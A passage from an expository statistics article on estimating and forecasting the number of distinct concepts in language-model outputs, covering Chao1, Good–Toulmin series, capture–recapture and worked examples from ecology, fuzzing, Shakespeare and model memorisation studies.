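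Under the standard model, concepts within one answer are also independent of each other, which is unrealistic for a language model that avoids repeating itself or groups related diseases. The lower bound doesn't need this assumption, because the expected values of Q1 and Q2 depend only on how often each concept appears, and so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument still works. Dependence within answers makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample. The answers must still be independent of each other.

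### Why there is no upper bound

Suppose the invented model can produce exactly 240 concepts, and we then add a million more that share 0.1 percent of the probability, so that each has a probability of one in a billion. In 1,000 draws we would expect to see just one of the added concepts, as a singleton, and 37 percent of samples of that size would contain none. One extra singleton raises the Chao1 total from 240 to 244, while the true total has risen to 1,000,240. No other calculation on the frequency counts could do better, because the two populations produce nearly the same samples.

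Mao and Lindsay prove that any method whose upper limit exceeds the true number at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the population, must often give an infinite upper limit. The frequency depends on the share of concepts that a sample typically finds. If it finds 150 out of 240, their formula implies an infinite limit in at least 44 percent of samples. For some populations, a method that always gives a finite limit will almost always set the limit too low. They also quote Good, who thought one could usually estimate "only an appropriate lower bound" to the number of species.

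Valid lower limits do exist. For the gene fragments, a cautious 95 percent lower limit is about 4,400 genes.

An upper bound requires a further assumption. *A majority of HIV persistence during antiretroviral therapy* uses Chao1 as the lower bound on the number of distinct viral sequences and derives the upper bound from an assumed curve for how common the sequences are. That upper bound is only as reliable as the curve, and we have no established curve for the concepts in a language model's outputs. *Saved in translation?*, a study of medieval French and Dutch literature, uses Chao1 on the grounds that a reliable lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate estimate of the total.

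### What a minimum probability makes possible

The million extra concepts can hide because each is so unlikely. If we knew that every concept had a probability of at least 1/k, there could be at most k of them, and a large enough sample would reveal their number. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, work out how large the sample must be:

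- With well over k·log k draws, every concept has almost certainly appeared, and the list is complete.
- With fewer draws, but many more than k/log k, the list is too short, but a good estimator can still find the total.
- With about k/log k draws or fewer, no estimator is reliable for every such population.

To prove the last point, Wu and Yang construct pairs of populations that differ widely in richness but produce nearly identical frequency counts.

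A good estimator needs a sample size proportional to (k/log k)·log²(1/ε) to get within εk of the true number. The table applies the formulas with ε = 0.05. Its figures are rough because the constants are exact only for very large k.

| Minimum probability | Draws needed if we just count the list | Draws sufficient for their estimator | Draws that any estimator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 520 | 90 |
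| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,900 | 660 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 31,000 | 5,300 |

The allowed error is 5 percent of k, not of the true number. With a floor of 1 in 10,000, the estimate may be off by 500, which is small if there are 8,000 concepts but makes the estimate useless if there are 300. When a model gives most of its probability to a few famous theorems, the number of concepts above the floor may well be far smaller than k.

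Wu and Yang's estimator counts each frequently seen concept as one and weights the rare ones using a Chebyshev polynomial, chosen to keep the bias small for every probability at or above the floor. In simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues with a floor of 1 in 10,000, it was more accurate than Chao1 on three of four kinds of population. Chao1 did better when all species were equally likely.

With the settings that Rajaraman and colleagues used, the estimator gives about 224 concepts for the invented sample if the floor is 1 in 1,000, and about 333 if it is 1 in 10,000. Only the assumed floor differs between the two estimates. With the lower floor, each singleton counts as 5.9 concepts and each doubleton as minus 8.8, so small changes in the counts have large effects on the estimate. A sample of 1,000 is also close to the minimum size that any estimator needs to be reliable at this floor.

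Language models pose a further problem because the theory requires that no concept lie below the floor. Declaring an effective support only means that we don't want to count such concepts, and they still turn up in the sample. If they have 3 percent of the probability together, they will contribute about 30 singletons to 1,000 answers, which at 5.9 each would add about 177 concepts to the estimate. Top-p sampling doesn't solve this, because it removes unlikely tokens, and a long answer made of fairly likely tokens can still be extremely unlikely. Because the sample can include concepts below the floor, the Chao1 figure of 240 doesn't show that 240 concepts are above any particular floor.

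### A precedent in software testing

Security researchers often test programs with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program millions of random inputs and records any crashes. If a week of fuzzing finds nothing, they want to know how much of the program's behavior remains unseen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as a species problem, in which each input is a draw and each distinct path through the program's code is a species.

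Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, including 447 singletons and 70 doubletons, which gives a Chao1 estimate of about 6,370 paths in total. After 24 hours it had found about 5,100 paths, with 95 singletons and 42 doubletons, and the estimate had dropped to about 5,200. By the end of the week it had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour "lower bound" was about 18 percent above the final estimate, while the 24-hour one was below the number of paths AFL eventually found.

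This may be partly because AFL violates the estimators' assumption that probabilities stay fixed. AFL keeps inputs that reach new parts of the program and makes variations of them, so the probabilities change during the test. New paths can appear in bursts, for example when a random input happens to contain the code that identifies a valid file.

Böhme also ran ten 100-hour tests on each of six programs. Within 12 hours, the average estimate for four of them was within 10 percent of the reference total, which was the estimate at 100 hours. The other two took 48 hours, and one of these, the library libxml2, shows how a lower bound behaves when a population has a long tail. The table gives averages over the runs, with the total calculated from the reported share of paths found:

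| Hours of testing | Paths found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5,071 | 8,900 |
| 48 | 6,672 | 9,900 |
| 100 | 7,656 | 11,600 |
| 800 | 10,846 | |

The estimated total kept rising with the sample size, and the number of paths found after 800 hours exceeded the first two estimates. Computing Chao1 at several sample sizes provides the same check for a language model. If the estimate is still rising, it is a lower bound and probably well below the true total.

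Language models suit these estimators better than AFL does in one respect, because with a fixed prompt and fresh sessions the probabilities don't change during sampling. Böhme excludes tools that deliberately take a new path with every input, because they don't produce the repeats that the estimators need. Asking a model for "one that isn't on this list yet" has the same effect.

Böhme's estimates cover only the paths the fuzzer can reach from its starting files, just as estimates for a language model cover only the concepts the prompt can elicit.

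Language models are also harder to study because their samples usually number in the thousands, while a fuzzer can run tens of millions of inputs in half a day. The fuzzer also gives every path an exact identifier, so two runs of the same path always count as one species, whereas the labelling rule determines whether two model outputs do.

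## Forecasting what more samples would find

Someone who has 1,000 answers and is thinking of paying for 1,000 more needs to know how many new concepts the next batch is likely to contain. This number is easier to estimate than the total number of concepts, because concepts too rare to turn up in the next batch hardly affect it. They can also check the forecast by drawing the batch and counting the new concepts.

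Statisticians write the size of the next batch as a multiple t of the existing sample. If the sample has 1,000 answers, t = 1 means 1,000 more and t = 100 means 100,000 more. Eriksson (2026) points out in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* that the two earlier problems are the ends of this scale, since a batch of one draw gives the missing mass and an endless batch gives the total number of concepts.

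### The Good–Toulmin series

I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published a formula for such forecasts in 1956. Orlitsky and colleagues derive it with the notation used above for Chao1, in which λ is a concept's expected number of appearances in N draws. In the Poisson model, which lets the sample size vary slightly at random, a concept is absent from the first sample with probability e^(−λ) and appears in the next tN draws with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The expected number of new concepts is therefore

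Σ e^(−λ) · (1 − e^(−tλ)).

Two steps turn this into something we can compute:

1. The standard expansion of the exponential gives 1 − e^(−tλ) = tλ − (tλ)²/2! + (tλ)³/3! − …
2. Multiplying by e^(−λ) and summing over all concepts gives t · Σ λe^(−λ) − t² · Σ λ²e^(−λ)/2! + …, and these sums are the expected frequency counts E[f1], E[f2] and so on.

Replacing the expected counts with the observed ones gives the forecast

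t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − …

The sum no longer contains the unknown probabilities. For Corbet's butterflies and another two years of trapping, t is 1 and the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species. For the invented sample of 1,000 answers, the first eight terms give 60 − 20 + 12 − 8 + 6 − 5 + 4 − 3 = 46. Each of the 32 concepts that appeared nine or more times adds one if its count is odd and subtracts one if it is even, so they mostly cancel out.

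The alternating signs are easier to understand from a species accumulation curve, which plots the number of distinct concepts against the number of draws. The singletons give the slope of the curve at the present sample size, the doubletons show how fast it is flattening, and the later counts add finer corrections. The formula also works for smaller samples. With t = −0.5, it predicts that a random half of the invented sample should contain about 113 of the 150 concepts. The second 500 answers therefore added about 37 concepts, and we expect the next 1,000 to add about 46.

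For t up to 1, Eriksson proves that no other method can have a worst-case squared error below half that of the series, which leaves little room for improvement. He also provides the first prediction intervals for the series with a theoretical guarantee, which holds for large samples. At t = 1, the squared standard error is the length of the list plus the forecast. For Corbet that is 620 + 75 = 695, so the standard error is about 26 and the 95 percent range is 23 to 127 new species.

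Eriksson extends the series to answers that name several concepts. As with Chao2, one counts the answers in which each concept appears, and t then refers to the number of answers. The concepts within an answer may depend on each other in any way, but their number must have a maximum, and the worst-case error grows in proportion to it. Prediction intervals for this case are still an open problem. Eriksson suggests ignoring the dependence if the number of pairs of concepts that first appeared in the same answer is small compared with the number of concepts found. Lists of twenty theorems would fail this test, since the first list alone contains 190 such pairs among 20 theorems.

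### Why the series explodes

A concept seen i times contributes plus or minus t^i to the forecast. At t = 1 that is never more than one. At t = 2 the first eight terms for the invented sample are

120 − 80 + 96 − 128 + 192 − 320 + 512 − 768 = −376,

and a single concept that appeared forty times would subtract another trillion.

Orlitsky and colleagues show how large the errors can get, using a population of two equally likely concepts. After twenty draws both have almost certainly appeared, so the right forecast is zero new concepts. But the series at t = 2 gives −2,048 if each appeared ten times, and +2,560 if the split was eleven to nine. The forecasts are still right on average, and in the Poisson model no other formula has this property for every population, but someone with only one set of draws can still get a forecast this far off.

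Cutting the series short doesn't solve the problem. For the invented sample at t = 2, the forecast is 120 with one term, 40 with two and 136 with three. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that any fixed stopping point gives a badly wrong forecast for some populations.

Good and Toulmin suggested a classical remedy for oscillating series, Euler's transformation. Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species: How many words did Shakespeare know?*, showed that it amounts to averaging the truncated sums. The weight of each sum is the chance of getting that number of successes in k independent trials, each of which succeeds with probability 1/(1+t). This is called binomial smoothing. Here it is for t = 2 and k = 8:

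| Terms kept | Truncated sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.9 percent |
| 1 | 120 | 15.6 percent |
| 2 | 40 | 27.3 percent |
| 3 | 136 | 27.3 percent |
| 4 | 8 | 17.1 percent |
| 5 | 200 | 6.8 percent |
| 6 | −120 | 1.7 percent |
| 7 | 392 | 0.2 percent |
| 8 | −376 | 0.02 percent |

The weighted average is 81 new concepts. Sums that are too high or too low largely cancel out, and the most extreme ones get almost no weight. People usually compute the same forecast by multiplying each term t^i·f(i) by the chance of at least i successes. Li and colleagues use a smoothed series of this kind for their theorem and disease counts.

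*UCS* (2026) applies the series to in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. It uses other stabilizers: it groups the high counts, damps the later terms and replaces any negative forecast with zero. Replacing negative forecasts is risky if the other two steps fail, because readers could take a forecast of zero to mean that the list is complete. For example, this step alone would turn the −376 above into zero.

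### Shakespeare's unused words

Efron and Thisted wanted to know how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works contain 884,647 words in all and 31,534 different ones, if "girl" and "girls" count as two. Of these, 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice.

If someone discovered as much new Shakespeare as we already have, the plain series predicts that it would contain 11,430 new words, with a standard error of 178. Fisher's curve, which he had fitted to butterflies and moths, gives 11,483. The two estimates agree to within half a percent, which is reassuring because the methods share few assumptions.

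The estimates no longer agree for ten times as much new Shakespeare. The smoothed series gives 45,188 new words with k = 9 (standard error 3,994) and 53,867 with k = 19 (standard error 702,566), while Fisher's curve gives 57,704. The standard error for k = 9 doesn't include bias. Efron and Thisted calculated, without assuming anything about how common the words are, that the k = 9 forecast could on average be as much as 134,000 words too low or 10,000 too high.

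Fisher's curve fits the observed counts closely. It predicts 4,305 words used twice, against the actual 4,343, and 2,281 used three times, against 2,292. But it implies that Shakespeare's vocabulary had no limit, so it must fail at some point. So its close fit to the observed counts is weak evidence that its forecasts for much larger samples are accurate.

Efron and Thisted settled for a lower bound. They adjusted the smoothed formula so that on average it cannot exceed the true number, however the probabilities are distributed, and concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more words. Chao1 would give about 23,800 more words.

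These forecasts assume that the new text resembles the old. Efron and Thisted note that their forecasts would not hold if the newly discovered works were business letters.

### From 1,000 answers to 100,000

With k = 8, the smoothed formula predicts about 47 new concepts for the invented sample at t = 1, practically the same as the plain series. At t = 100 it predicts about 248. The second forecast is the sum of these contributions:

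| Times seen | Number of concepts | Weight at t = 100 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 7.7 | 459 |
| 2 | 20 | −26.4 | −528 |
| 3 | 12 | 52.4 | 628 |
| 4 | 8 | −65.2 | −521 |
| 5 | 6 | 52.0 | 312 |
| 6 | 5 | −25.9 | −130 |
| 7 | 4 | 7.4 | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | −0.9 | −3 |

Suppose one concept had appeared four times instead of three. Its weight in the forecast would change from 52.4 to −65.2, and the forecast would fall from 248 to 130. One extra mention of a concept already on the list would nearly halve the number of new concepts we expect to find. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) contrasts this with the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which barely changes when we remove a single observation. It concludes that forecasts far ahead require further assumptions or some form of stabilization. Smoothing is one form of stabilization, but it is not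 enough at t = 100.

The forecast also depends on k. With k = 8, the weights approach 8, −28, 56, −70, 56, −28, 8 and −1 as t grows, and the forecast for this sample approaches its maximum of about 257 new concepts, which it would not exceed even for a trillion further draws. With k = 2, the limiting weights are 2 and −1, which give the second-order jackknife again. The forecast for t = 100 is in effect an eighth-order jackknife estimate of the total number of missing concepts, and barely depends on the number 100,000.

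### How far ahead a forecast can reach

For forty years, the smoothed formula had no guarantee when t exceeds 1 and no principled way to choose k, until Orlitsky and colleagues supplied both. They measure the error as a share of the number of further draws, and prove that the worst-case average of its square is at most about N^(−1/t). Keeping this guarantee when t doubles requires squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 answers to a million. The largest t that can be forecast reliably therefore grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, which is 6.9 for 1,000 answers and 13.8 for a million. These values are only rough limits, but t = 100 is far beyond both.

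They also prove that no formula can forecast much further ahead than this. If one could, adding its forecast to the number of concepts already seen would estimate the total more accurately than Wu and Yang's lower limits on the error allow.

Moderate forecasts can work well in practice. Orlitsky and colleagues could accurately predict the number of distinct words in *Hamlet* (4,804 out of 31,999 total words) from a fifth of the text, which corresponds to t = 4.

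Polyanskiy and Wu (2019), in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation*, found, up to logarithmic factors, how fast the best possible error shrinks as the sample grows. It shrinks as 1/√N for t up to 1, like the error of an ordinary average, and as N^(−1/(t+1)) for larger t. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many answers at t = 1, 64 times as many at t = 5 and 2,000 times as many at t = 10.

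One way to reach further is to assume a shape for the rare end of the population. Favaro and Naulet (2021), in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*, assume a power law, in which the number of concepts with a probability above x is roughly proportional to x^(−α) for small x. The number of distinct concepts then grows as the sample size to the power α. Eriksson estimates α by the share of singletons on the list, which gives the forecast

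(number of concepts seen) · ((1+t)^α − 1).

In the invented example, α is 60/150 = 0.4, and the formula gives 48 new concepts at t = 1 and 800 at t = 100.

Favaro and Naulet show that under the power-law assumption, the reach grows faster than logarithmically with N. The logarithm of t can be as large as about N^(α/2)/√(log N). For α = 0.4 and a billion draws, this allows t to be about a million. For 1,000 draws, t can be only about 4.5, no better than without the assumption. These figures ignore constants, but they suggest that assuming a power law extends the reach little for samples of the size people usually take from language models. The assumption can be partly tested, because under a power law the share of singletons stays constant as the sample grows, as Corbet believed it did for his butterflies. If the share falls steadily, the formula will predict too many new concepts.

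Deng, Daley and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the Number of Species to Attain Sufficient Representation*, take another approach and replace the series with a ratio of two polynomials. The ratio matches the series for small t, but levels off for large t. For the invented sample, the version that uses f1 to f3 and the length of the list predicts a total of

(1+t)(150 + 60t) / (1 + t + 2t²/15)

concepts, including the 150 already seen. More terms do not always help. With two more frequency counts, the denominator becomes zero at about t = 38, and Deng and colleagues discard such versions.

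The table compares the three methods on the invented sample. The standard errors come from Eriksson's formula and do not include bias. The last column gives upper and lower limits that require no assumption about the population. The upper limit is t·f1, because the chance of a new concept cannot rise above its present 6 percent. The lower limit applies the reasoning behind Chao1 to a finite batch and equals 90 · (1 − e^(−2t/3)).

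| Further answers | Smoothed series, k = 8 | Standard error | Ratio of polynomials | Power law | Outer limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 | 12 | 47 | 48 | 44 to 60 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 30 | 79 | 83 | 66 to 120 |
| 5,000 | 140 | 104 | 139 | 157 | 87 to 300 |
| 10,000 | 184 | 182 | 189 | 241 | 90 to 600 |
| 100,000 | 248 | 323 | 283 | 800 | 90 to 6,000 |

(The outer limits hold for expected counts, so chance can shift them as well.)

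At t = 1 and t = 2, the choice of method hardly matters. At t = 5, the forecasts are still similar, but the standard error is already about three quarters of the forecast. At t = 100, we can infer little more from the sample than that the number is probably between 90 and 6,000. Smoothing also affects the forecast there, which rises from 248 to 332 if we use the success probability that Orlitsky and colleagues recommend, 2/(2+t), and their rule for k.

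Bias can make the smoothed series much less accurate than its standard error suggests. Eriksson computed 95 percent intervals for the recommended version with samples of 1,000 draws and t = 5. The intervals contained the true number 15 percent of the time for words drawn at random from *Hamlet*, and practically never for US surnames. He then built a new formula by searching for the weights with the smallest worst-case error. Its intervals contained the true number about 95 percent of the time in both cases, but only 78 percent of the time for a population of 5,000 equally likely species. Claude Fable 5, a language model, helped substantially with the proof of how fast the formula's worst-case error shrinks.

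Eriksson also compared methods on butterfly records, messages on a social network, DNA fragments and packs of trading cards. No method was best on every dataset, and the power-law formulas were not clearly better for large t, where in theory they should be. The results for the messages looked completely different after shuffling, which suggests that the mix of senders changed over time. A language-model sample that spans an unannounced model update could have the same problem.

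### Fifty-token strings from open models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran the longest test of such a forecast on language models in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). To find out how much training data open models can reproduce word for word, they prompted nine models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched the output for 50-token strings that also occur in the training data. Each distinct string counts as one species. As with a fuzzer's paths, it is clear whether two strings are the same. But a long copied passage contains many overlapping 50-token strings, so the draws are not independent.

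To look beyond the billion tokens, they applied Good–Turing repeatedly in a simulation:

1. Estimate the probability that the next memorised string is new, and a smoothed probability for each string already seen.
2. Draw an outcome at random according to these probabilities.
3. Add it to the frequency counts and return to the first step.

GPT-Neo 6B had produced 591,475 distinct memorised strings, and the simulation extrapolated this to 3.56 million. Nasr and colleagues then generated about 500 times as much text from the model and found over 30 million, more than eight times the simulation's figure. They had presented the 3.56 million as a lower bound on the total, without tying it to a number of further draws, so the larger count didn't contradict it. But it greatly underestimated how much the model had memorised. The simulation was more accurate when it started from a larger sample.

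The long run also reversed a ranking. After a billion tokens, the smaller model Pythia 1.4B had produced more distinct strings than GPT-Neo 6B, but later its rate of new strings dropped and GPT-Neo overtook it. An appendix gives the results of Chao1 and of two other estimators of population size, named after Chiu and Zelterman:

| | Pythia 1.4B | GPT-Neo 6B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strings in a billion tokens | 811,384 | 591,475 |
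| Repeated Good–Turing | 4.37 million | 3.56 million |
| Chao1 | 2.41 million | 2.29 million |
| Chiu | 2.63 million | 2.49 million |
| Zelterman | 2.67 million | 2.47 million |

All four estimators wrongly ranked Pythia first. Chao1 was also the furthest off for GPT-Neo: its estimate was less than a thirteenth of the number eventually found. Lower bounds can be valid for two models and still rank them incorrectly, because one bound may be much further below the true value than the other.

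Memorised strings made up 0.45 percent of Pythia's tokens and 0.22 percent of GPT-Neo's, so a billion tokens from Pythia contained about twice as much memorised text. GPT-Neo repeated itself less, with about 27 distinct strings per 100 memorised tokens, compared with 18 for Pythia. When Nasr and colleagues plotted distinct strings against the amount of memorised text instead of all text, GPT-Neo had more distinct strings at every point. Anyone comparing two models' lists of theorems should likewise do so at the same number of theorem mentions, not the same number of queries.

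These models are small and old by current standards, and memorised strings may have a longer tail than theorems or diseases do. A more recent check by Spangher and colleagues covers a much shorter range. They forecast how much additional pieces of prompt would improve a model's performance, rather than how many pieces there would be, and found negligible errors up to eight pieces ahead.

Developers can run a similar check on their own samples. Eriksson suggests treating the first part of the data as the sample and the rest as the future. With 1,000 answers, a developer could use the first 200 to forecast how many new concepts the other 800 contain, then compare the forecast with the actual count. This tests the method at t = 4 and needs no new samples, but it cannot show whether a forecast for t = 100 would hold.

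## Capture–recapture with repeated samples

Splitting a sample in two can both test a forecast and estimate the total number of concepts. Capture–recapture, or mark-and-recapture, counts how many concepts two samples have in common. A larger overlap suggests that the samples have missed a smaller share of the concepts. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord, and to Lincoln, who reinvented it in 1930 to count waterfowl.

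Suppose a biologist catches n1 fish, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of n2 fish contains m with a mark. If marked fish are as common in this catch as in the lake, then m/n2 = n1/T, where T is the number of fish in the lake. Solving for T gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

T = n1 · n2 / m.

The estimate assumes that the population stays the same between catches, that marks don't fall off, that being caught once doesn't change a fish's chance of being caught again, and that all fish are equally easy to catch. With a language model, a fixed prompt keeps the population the same, and fresh sessions keep the samples independent. The labelling rule serves as the mark, and if it counts a paraphrase as a new concept, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The main problem is the assumption of equal chances, because language models name some concepts far more often than others.

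If we split the invented sample of 1,000 answers randomly into two halves, each half contains about 113 of the sample's 150 concepts. The halves therefore share about 113 + 113 − 150 = 76 concepts. The capture–recapture estimate is 113 × 113/76 ≈ 168 concepts in total, 18 of which are missing from the sample.

The formula needs a correction for small samples, if only because it divides by zero when there is no overlap. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes*, a 2017 study of the method's uses in astronomy, gives Chapman's 1951 version, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. For the two halves, this also gives 168. Webster and Kemp found that Chapman's estimate is often too small, and that the right formula depends on whether the searchers stopped at a preset number of finds. Their formula gives 169, with a standard error of about 7. Two standard errors either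 side gives a range of about 155 to 183, but Chao1, which is meant as a lower bound, gave 240. The standard error reflects only random variation and leaves out the error from assuming that every concept is equally likely to appear.

### Why unequal probabilities lower the estimate

Let a be a concept's chance of appearing in one half and b its chance of appearing in the other. The expected overlap is the sum of a·b over all concepts. If the true number of concepts is K, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate comes out at about

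K / (1 + cov(a, b) / (mean of a × mean of b)),

where cov is the covariance, which is positive if concepts that are likely to appear in one half are also likely to appear in the other. Two halves of the same sample have a = b, so the covariance is a variance and can't be negative. Apart from chance, the estimate is then at most K, and it equals K only if every concept has the same chance of appearing.

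A simpler model assumes outright that all T concepts are equally likely on every draw. N draws miss a given concept with probability of about e^(−N/T), so the expected number of distinct concepts is

u = T(1 − e^(−N/T)).

Statisticians call this an occupancy model, after the problem of throwing balls at random into boxes and counting the occupied boxes. With N = 1,000 and u = 150, the solution is T ≈ 150.2, so the list would be nearly complete. But the sample has 60 singletons, and we would expect only about one if 150 concepts were equally likely, which rules this model out.

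The occupancy model gives a lower estimate than the comparison of the two halves because it is more sensitive to the common concepts. Concepts with probabilities of 1 percent and 10 percent are both almost certain to appear in 500 answers, so the difference between them barely affects the overlap. In the occupancy model, however, the 720 mentions of the 32 most common concepts raise the expected number of mentions for every concept.

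Still, splitting the sample into two halves discards a lot of information, since a concept mentioned once in each half counts the same as one mentioned a hundred times in each. Using smaller batches recovers some of it. Chao2, the version of Chao1 that uses presence or absence, includes a small-sample factor of (b − 1)/b for b batches. With two batches, it gives the same estimate as Lincoln–Petersen, 18 missing concepts. With ten batches of 100 answers, it gives about 80, and with 1,000 batches of one answer, it becomes Chao1 and gives 90.

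Estimates that assume equal probabilities are still in use. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* typically takes ten answers to a question and estimates how many different meanings the model could give. It starts with the coverage ratio. If ten answers have four meanings, two of which appear only once, the estimate is 4/0.8 = 5. The ratio is undefined if all ten meanings differ, so the paper combines it with a second measure based on how strongly the answers imply one another. Using the combined estimate to correct a standard measure of uncertainty reduced that measure's error in all 20 pairings of a model with a set of questions. The estimate is probably still too low, but an undercount does little harm if it is similar across questions, because the aim is to spot questions on which the model is unsure.

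Equal probabilities are more plausible when software assigns labels at random. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) uses random calendar dates attached to runs of language-model agents to estimate that there were about 876 runs. Lütje notes that unequal probabilities could only make this estimate too low.

### Samples that favour different concepts

The covariance can be negative if the two samples come from different prompts or models. Suppose a model can name 200 diseases, of which 100 are infections and 100 are inherited disorders. Each of two samples finds 100 diseases, but the overlap depends on which ones they tend to find:

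| Chances of finding a disease | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both samples: 50 percent for every disease | 50 | 200 |
| Both samples: 90 percent for infections, 10 percent for inherited disorders | 82 | 122 |
| One sample as in the row above, the other with the two chances swapped | 18 | 556 |

The true total is 200 in every row. A developer who compares a prompt about tropical travel with one about family history could get the estimate of 556 and conclude that the model could still name hundreds more diseases.

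Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) may have run into this problem with lists compiled by people in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*. They wanted to know how many causes and effects people recognise, such as "virus" and "sickness", and treated three collections as independent samples. The two largest were 5,316 terms from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and 12,741 from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They counted two terms as the same if their computed similarity exceeded 0.95. They estimated that people recognise about 293,000 causes and effects, less than 6 percent of which were in the collections.

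An overlap of only about 230 terms between the two largest lists would produce a total that high. But we would expect a small overlap even if the total were much smaller, because the lists contain different kinds of terms. Wikidata has many names of chemicals and events, and about a third of its terms contain capital letters, while none of ConceptNet's do. The strict matching rule also reduces the overlap because it treats many paraphrases as different terms.

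### Product ideas from GPT-4

In *Mark-Evaluate*, Mordido and Meinel (2020) applied capture–recapture to generated text before the current generation of models. They pooled human-written and generated sentences, so they knew the total. They then estimated that total by capture–recapture, treating sentences as captured if they were close in meaning to sentences from the other set. When generated text is unlike human text, few sentences are captured and the estimate is far off, so they used the size of the error to measure the quality of the generated text.

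Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *I2D2*, estimated how many distinct statements there were in a collection of everyday facts written by GPT-2 XL, such as "A board game should have at least two players." They drew two random samples of 30 percent each and counted a statement as recaptured if its wording closely matched one in the first sample. They estimated at least three times as many distinct statements per topic as in GenericsKB, a collection extracted from existing text. Each line of the GPT-2 XL collection had the same chance of being drawn, but a fact that appears in ten wordings is still more likely to turn up than one that appears once. The estimate covers only that collection, not everything the model could have written.

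Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, tried to estimate how many ideas a model could produce. They asked a version of GPT-4 for new products that would sell to American college students for less than $50. Each session produced around 1,200 ideas in batches of 30, with all earlier ideas still in the conversation. They ran each prompt five times and averaged the results. They counted an idea as a repeat if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea was at least 0.8. Cosine similarity measures closeness in meaning and has a maximum of 1. A different threshold would have given different totals.

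They compared a plain request with a chain-of-thought prompt, which told the model to work in steps: list 100 short titles, make them bolder and more different, then write descriptions. To get from repeats to a total, they solved the occupancy equation for T. We can redo the calculation for the plain prompt:

1. With 13.8 percent repeats, 1,200 ideas include about 1,034 distinct ones.
2. The equation is therefore 1,034 = T(1 − e^(−1,200/T)).
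3. The solution is T ≈ 3,940.

| | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repeats | 13.8 percent | 11.7 percent |
| Published total | about 3,700 | about 4,700 |
| Recalculated with N = 1,200 | 3,940 | 4,720 |

The chain-of-thought figures agree. The published total for the plain prompt would be right if its sessions had averaged about 1,130 ideas, which may be consistent with "around 1,200". In any case, the result is sensitive to the repeat rate. One percentage point more repeats would lower the 3,940 to about 3,640, and one point fewer would raise it to about 4,280.

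The assumption that all ideas are equally likely is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. In about 1,200 ideas from the study's other pools, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times, and a bedside caddy 25 times. If 3,700 ideas were equally likely, each would appear 0.3 times on average in a sample of that size, and the most frequent would appear about four times. The other pools came from many prompts and mostly from shorter sessions, so they don't show exactly how uneven the long sessions were, but they make equal probabilities very hard to believe. Uneven probabilities would make the estimated totals too low.

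The draws were not independent either, because GPT-4 could see its earlier ideas. This reduces repeats and makes the estimate too high. If fresh sessions had produced twice as many repeats as the plain prompt did, the estimate would have been about 1,750. Since the two errors work in opposite directions and we don't know the size of either, the estimate of 3,700 is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

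The comparison between the prompts has the same weakness. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model that no two ideas should be the same, so fewer repeats may only mean that it followed this instruction. Meincke and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought prompting made new ideas less similar to earlier ones for about the first 750 ideas. After that the difference was negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a pool a quarter larger.

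Meincke and colleagues state that their method can't estimate the total number of ideas in a space, only how many distinct ideas a particular technique can find. They borrowed it from *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2009), a study of people's ideas. The study's 1,368 ideas suited the method better because they came from parallel efforts in which people typically didn't know what others had already proposed. Kornish and Ulrich estimated that there were about 1,000 distinct ideas for the narrowest topic and more than 2,000 for broader ones.

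The GPT-4 totals are also out of date. In a July 2026 follow-up, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues found that newer models produce more diverse ideas and that pooling ideas from several companies' models adds variety. As their number grew from 100 to 1,000, the ideas covered more of the range of possible products, and this coverage did not level off. This suggests that 1,000 ideas are nowhere near exhausting the supply, but it doesn't show how large the supply is.

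### Counting collisions

The birthday paradox gives a quicker check. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of a match. N draws form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If T concepts are equally likely, each pair matches with probability 1/T, so the first match tends to come after roughly √T draws. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses this to test image generators. If samples of s images usually contain a duplicate, the generator's support probably contains around s² distinct images.

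Estimates based on repeats can be too low when a few concepts are very common. The invented sample has 499,500 pairs of answers, and in at least 8,100 of them both answers name the same concept. Dividing the first number by the second gives an estimate of at most 61 equally likely concepts, although the sample already contains 150. At least about 95 percent of the matching pairs come from the 32 most common concepts, so the estimate gives almost no information about rare ones.

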